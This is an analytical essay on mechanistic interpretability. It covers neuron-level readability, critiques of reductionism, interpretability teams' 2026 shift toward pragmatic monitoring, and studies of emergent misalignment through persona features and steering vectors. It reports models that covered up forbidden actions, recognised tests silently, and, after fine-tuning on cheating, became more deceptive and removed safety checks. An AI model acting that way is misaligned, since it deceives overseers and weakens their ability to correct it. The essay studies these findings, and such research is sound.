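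In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) question whether anyone needs to replace the neurons at all. They look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in a Llama model is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, although the two inputs are unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. They agree that facts are spread over many neurons, since one usually has to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally stand for related concepts.

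Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped find that evidence in 2019, in an image model circuit where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The essay reports that no later neuron reads the combination, so the network was not storing a hidden car feature there. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on what counts as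 a single job. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" and grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" has one job if its history is known, but perhaps three otherwise.

If these results hold up for other models, the March 2025 graphs contain what Franklin-Hall calls a carving error, a division of the system into the wrong parts. The graphs could still be useful, just as biochemists learned a good deal from microsomes before replacing them with ribosomes. The results would even help the mechanists, because a network of readable neurons is easier to decompose than one in superposition. Defenders of features can reply that nobody has yet traced anything like the Dallas case through neurons and tested it as thoroughly.

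Interpretability researchers and mechanists increasingly identify a part by what it does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. This fits the way mechanists tie entities to their activities.

### Doubts about the whole aim

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the search for such parts. They argue that a large model is a complex system, with countless weak interactions among its components, and that scientists study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

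They also argue that any explanation people can grasp must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Their reason is that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while people can only grasp an explanation of about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could be far smaller.

This argument succeeds against a short explanation of a whole model. But mechanists explain one phenomenon at a time, and the account of "Austin" fits into a paragraph because it leaves out everything Haiku does with poetry or French. No biologist can explain a whole cell in a paragraph either. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because the graph failed on one of them, the scrambled request for malware. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method would very likely miss important computations in a safety audit.

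Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with the field's record. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 the company reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, a related way to extract features, after a simple baseline did better than they did at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the research has produced almost nothing. They recommend studying representations, which are patterns across many neurons, and altering them to control what a model does.

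Hendrycks and Hiscott call the mechanistic approach "reductionist", but their alternative is close to what many mechanists recommend. Craver's levels allow a mechanism to have large parts, and an account of the weather in terms of fronts and air masses is still an account of organized parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott also infer that organization matters more than individual components, because models often keep their overall behaviour when someone removes entire layers. Povich and Craver could accept that. The two sides disagree mainly about where to begin. Working from the top requires a hypothesis first, while tracing can reveal mechanisms that nobody had in mind. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" active before Haiku had begun the line that ends in that word, at the end of the previous line, although they had expected it to improvise its rhymes. When they activated features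 for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended in the chosen word 70 per cent of the time.

People inside the field share some of the doubts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many of the leading groups, lists the right way to decompose a network among the unsolved problems.

### The change of aim in 2026

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, the lead author of the Haiku study, announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities (Lindsey 2026). The team's main aim, he wrote, had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. That has proved difficult. Over the previous year the team had turned to research that could help with safety within about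 18 months, and to describing what models do at several levels of abstraction.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems and measuring progress on them. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and had worked out the adding network's mechanism, gave one reason in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested, Anthropic's researchers found a simple difference between two sets of activations useful and did not need a nearly complete account of the model.

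Lindsey's reasons have more to do with models than with philosophy. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this behaviour.

The team's newer tools mostly translate activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a model together. The first describes a set of activations in ordinary language, and the second tries to recover the activations from that description alone. The better the recovery, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation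 as a test without saying so, which the researchers confirmed by other methods. But the training does not reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that people can't read.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, based on how small changes in the activations there would affect later layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) described a version that more reliably picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. According to Lindsey, tools that turn activations into text are now the basis for monitors that Anthropic uses on its deployed models, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

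On the Dallas prompt, a tool of this kind might detect "Texas" in the activations. It would not show how "Dallas" led to "Texas" or how "Texas" led to "Austin". In mechanistic terms, it identifies a stage but omits the activities, so the description lacks productive continuity. Researchers can fill in some of this by changing the activations and observing the result, but the steps between one reading and the next remain a black box.

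The change conflicts most with the position of Kästner and Crook, who wanted an understanding of the whole system for the sake of safety, because a leading team now pursues safety without waiting for that understanding. Rabiza's account is less affected, because its possible components always included patterns of activations, although putting the components back together has become less urgent. The new priorities fit the views of Williams and colleagues quite well, since behaviour guides the search when an investigation starts from an incident, and the team now studies several levels of abstraction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept a translated activation as evidence, but by their definition it becomes an explanation only when someone has tested what the activation causes. The decision is some evidence that understanding what networks contain takes longer than the field had hoped, but it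 does not refute their conjecture that people can understand it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended something similar. They were right that a complete account was a poor basis for near-term safety work, but the audit of Opus 4.6 shows that they expected too little from looking inside models. Anthropic also still looks for causes. Explaining why a model attacked a computer system means finding the mechanism behind one event, and investigators can do that with a sketch that has large parts and several black boxes.

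For a reductionist, the complete account would have supplied the connecting statements needed to derive a theory of the model's behaviour from its weights. Anthropic has every weight of its own models, but when it traced two-digit addition in one of the smaller ones in 2025, about a fifth of the neurons' output remained unexplained. The safety work it now puts first does not depend on such a derivation, though its change of priorities does not show that the derivation is impossible.

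## Emergent misalignment: behavioural studies and internal features

In 2025, researchers studying the behaviour of language models found that training a model to do one bad thing could make it harmful in general. Others then looked inside such models for an explanation. Cytologists once helped geneticists in a similar way, by answering a question that breeding experiments could not, so this research is a good test of whether Darden and Maull's idea of an interfield theory applies to neural networks. The comparison is this report's own, though *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also divides existing studies into a behavioural side and an interpretability side.

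### From insecure code to harmful advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the behaviour they called emergent misalignment by fine-tuning language models, which means training finished models further on a smaller set of examples. Each of their 6,000 examples paired an ordinary programming request with code that had a security flaw, and the answers never mentioned the flaw. The fine-tuned models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects.

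Drake and Eberstadt (2026) describe the test in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. The model answers eight open questions, none about code, many times each. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which keeps garbled text out of the count. About 20 per cent of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o were misaligned, and about 50 per cent from the newer GPT-4.1. However, Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

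Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. In the first, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. In the second, models were fine-tuned on nearly the same insecure code, but the requests explained that it was for a security course, and these models mostly did not become misaligned either. The flaws in the code therefore cannot explain the effect alone. It seems to depend also on what the examples imply about the person writing them.

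Later studies found the effect in many settings but not in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with 240 new prompts. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. At the last checkpoint before the effect appeared, the models had already learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average. Training on bad advice produces misalignment more effectively than training on bad code. Using bad advice, Edward Turner and colleagues got up to 40 per cent misaligned answers from a model with 14 billion weights.

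These experiments show when the effect occurs, but not why such narrow training changes behaviour so broadly. They also cannot show whether fine-tuning created a new tendency or strengthened one the model already had.

### Persona features, shared directions and persona vectors

Three groups looked for the answer in the models' activations, and all of them found directions. These are patterns that researchers can add to a model's activations (steering) or remove from them (ablation) while the model runs.

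In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first extended the behavioural result to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They then used 44 test questions to compare 2.1 million features of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

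The strongest of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Activating it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation also rose more in every misaligned model in the study than in any aligned one.

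Wang and colleagues propose the following explanation:

1. While learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many characters, including bad ones.
2. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad character, because such a character makes bad advice more likely.
3. The character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model becomes misaligned in general.

Wang and colleagues tested the second step by activating the toxic persona feature in the original model without any fine-tuning. The model became better at predicting all the sets of bad advice and worse at predicting almost all the sets of good advice. For the first step, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in a model's original training and can still steer the finished model. But Wang and colleagues' account is a mechanism sketch, because they do not know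 how fine-tuning activates the feature or how the feature interacts with others to produce an answer.

Anna Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a simpler method, which Nadaf describes. They averaged one misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Removing the resulting direction from every layer cut misaligned answers from 17 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Removing the same direction from two models fine-tuned on other data reduced misalignment by 90 and 78 per cent. This suggested that different kinds of bad training lead to much the same internal change.

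Runjin Chen and colleagues derived persona vectors from verbal descriptions of traits, such as "evil". As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is the difference between the average activations of responses with and without the trait. Nadaf reports that these vectors predicted how fine-tuning would change a model's traits and could be used to strengthen or weaken those traits. Drake and Eberstadt built a vector by the same procedure and added it to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that had not been fine-tuned to misbehave. This raised the share of misaligned answers to 11.5 per cent.

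### Later interventions

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested these claims on open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found features for sarcasm, manipulation and rule-breaking characters in four models. About a fifth of the features they selected caused misalignment when activated, while features picked at random almost never did.

Nadaf looked for the bad character in an unmodified model with 14 billion parameters, before any bad training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from the difference between the two runs, then removed or added them.

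| Study | Intervention | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetter and colleagues | Activate one feature in a model fine-tuned on good advice | 0% | 62% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Suppress one feature in models fine-tuned on bad advice | 17–28% | About 1% |
| Nadaf | Remove the directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% | 0% |
| Nadaf | Add the directions to the unmodified model | 0% | 45.4% |
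| Drake and Eberstadt | Remove a misaligned model's own direction | 21% | 10% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Steer away from the direction throughout fine-tuning (7-billion-weight model) | 24% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues | Remove, from a model trained on bad medical advice, the direction found in an insecure-code model | 4.5% | 15.3% |

The studies used different judges and questions, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable. In Nadaf's removal experiment and both of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, repeating the operation with random directions did not produce the effect shown.

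In Nadaf's experiment, the intervention that prevented misalignment also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The intervention may therefore have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. When Nadaf removed the same directions from a model that was already misaligned, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared. Soligo and colleagues had removed nearly all the misalignment, but they used a direction taken from a misaligned model. This suggests that fine-tuning may add something to the character that the original model does not contain.

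Steering a model away from a bad character during training made it worse, which seems paradoxical. Drake and Eberstadt think the training compensates for the steering. The same reasoning explains a method of Chen and colleagues, who add the bad vector during training so that the training is less likely to strengthen it, then remove it afterwards.

### Rival explanations

Li and colleagues doubt that a model acquires a general evil character. They think fine-tuning simply has more effect on prompts that resemble the training examples. Using the model's activations before fine-tuning, they measured how close 822 ordinary user prompts were to the bad training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73.

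They also instructed unmodified models to be evil, and found an average correlation of only −0.08. But the four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one of them, Olmo, the instruction produced as strong a pattern as fine-tuning did. The result is also compatible with a modest form of Wang's account, because fine-tuning could strengthen a bad character more on some prompts than on others.

The results in the last row of the table are harder to reconcile with a single shared direction. Li and colleagues found that models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The cosine between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Drake and Eberstadt likewise found only partial overlap among four kinds of bad data. These findings raise a computational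 version of Sullivan's objection about memory experiments, that one name may cover several phenomena.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a different explanation, that fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. Two results suggest this explanation is incomplete. Wang and colleagues got just as much misalignment by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning on secure code moved a model about as far back toward its earlier state as insecure code did, without making it misaligned.

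### Does a bridge connect the two fields?

Behavioural researchers could vary the training data and learn that the apparent purpose of the code mattered, but they could not find out what had changed inside the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues from behaviour that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters apart, and calls for internal measurements to test the idea. Interpretability researchers, in turn, needed behavioural tests to know which features mattered. Using only the training data, Wang and colleagues could produce a list of the 100 features that changed most, which included the four main persona features, but they needed the models' answers to tell which of the candidates caused misalignment.

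They mainly assert a causal relation, in which activity in certain directions makes harmful answers more likely. Calling such a direction a "persona" adds a claim about what it represents, and the evidence for that is weaker. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used a different method to find features, and the feature that dominated a Qwen model's misalignment had a cosine similarity of only about 0.17 with an "evil" persona vector.

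The internal findings led to predictions about behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5 per cent bad data. The behavioural test detected misalignment only at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tasks. It scored zero for misalignment, but the feature was more active than in a model trained on honest examples. In further tests, the cheating model was more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

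Researchers have also tried to predict which data will cause undesirable behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model a particular trait. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much a bad character would help a model learn each of four datasets, and this measure correctly ranked the datasets by how much misalignment they caused. The result is encouraging, but a random ordering of four datasets would be correct one time in 24.

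Strengthening a bad character may not be enough to cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The researchers suspect that the question-and-answer form, or the style of machine-written text, plays an important part. Li and colleagues had independent evidence that form matters. Rewriting data between advice and code changed the misalignment rate by about half on average, and the advice form produced more misalignment.

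Interpretability researchers, in turn, have new behavioural results to explain. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of harmless answers. The model passed the usual test but still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding data. In a possibly related result, Wang and colleagues had found that retraining a misaligned model on good health advice nearly eliminated its misalignment but did not return the toxic persona feature to its original level. Both groups now face the question of whether that remaining activity marks hidden misalignment.

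None of this derives a law of behaviour from the weights. The nearest thing to a bridge law is the relation Li and colleagues found between a distance inside the model and the harmfulness of its answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly predicts alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. But these are correlations, and Li's holds for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. When Li and colleagues paraphrased a question or added random tokens to it, the harmfulness of the answers changed in ways that distance hardly predicted. Nagel's model requires a relation that allows a behavioural term to be replaced with an internal one, and nobody could use these correlations to do that.

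### Where the parallel is weak

The two groups are much less separate than geneticists and cytologists were. Owain Evans is an author of both the original behavioural paper and the paper on persona vectors. Soligo and Turner worked together on the bad-advice models and on the shared direction, and Wang and colleagues did both kinds of research in one paper. This overlap does not settle whether the groups belong to separate fields, because Bridges also bred flies and examined their chromosomes himself, and Darden and Maull define fields by problems and techniques, not by people.

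The overlap in methods matters more. Wang and colleagues chose their ten features for their effect on misalignment, so that effect is not separate evidence for the theory. Bridges, by contrast, could count chromosomes without knowing a fly's eye colour. The better evidence is that the features also worked in models fine-tuned on different subjects, and that similar features appeared in other laboratories' models. Behavioural and internal studies may be better described as two sets of techniques within one young field, though Darden and Maull's definition doesn't settle the matter.

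Behavioural researchers also have few stable regularities to offer. Mendel's ratios held in peas and in flies, whereas the rate of emergent misalignment depends on the model, the data and the method of fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt found 3.4 per cent misaligned answers when they trained a small set of added weights on insecure code, and 0.3 per cent when they trained all the weights on the same examples. With bad medical advice, the rate exceeded 20 per cent under both methods. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rate also shifts substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with another judge or threshold. The control that made the original finding striking, insecure code presented as teaching material, is also unreliable. In Nadaf's 14-billion-weight model, it caused at least as much misalignment as the plain version.

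The most serious doubt is whether a direction that steers a model describes how the model works. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for caution. For a small push, the change in a model's output is approximately

change in output = α J v

where v is the direction, α the strength of the push, and J a table of numbers that states how each activation affects the output. If some other direction u has no effect, so that J u = 0, then

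J (v + u) = J v

and steering with v + u does the same as steering with v. Whenever such a u exists, infinitely many directions have the same effect, and the experiment cannot show which of them the model uses. It also means that two directions can have a low cosine and still steer alike, so the small overlaps between different researchers' directions are less damaging than they look.

Ablation is a more demanding test than steering, because it removes only as much of a pattern as the activations contain, while steering adds the same pattern whatever the model is doing. Adding Drake and Eberstadt's persona vector caused misalignment, but removing it from a misaligned model did not reduce the rate of misalignment. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the opposite result in four families of models fine-tuned on insecure code, where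 the symptom was answering ordinary questions with code. Subtracting a direction strongly suppressed this habit, but adding the direction to the original models barely produced it.

IPTG, which Gilbert and Müller-Hill used to isolate the lac repressor, was a similar tool. It switches on the lac genes but is not part of the cell's mechanism. A persona vector may likewise be a tool for manipulating a mechanism that researchers have yet to describe. Wang and colleagues suggest that describing it may require studying circuits to learn how these features interact with one another and with the model's inputs and outputs.
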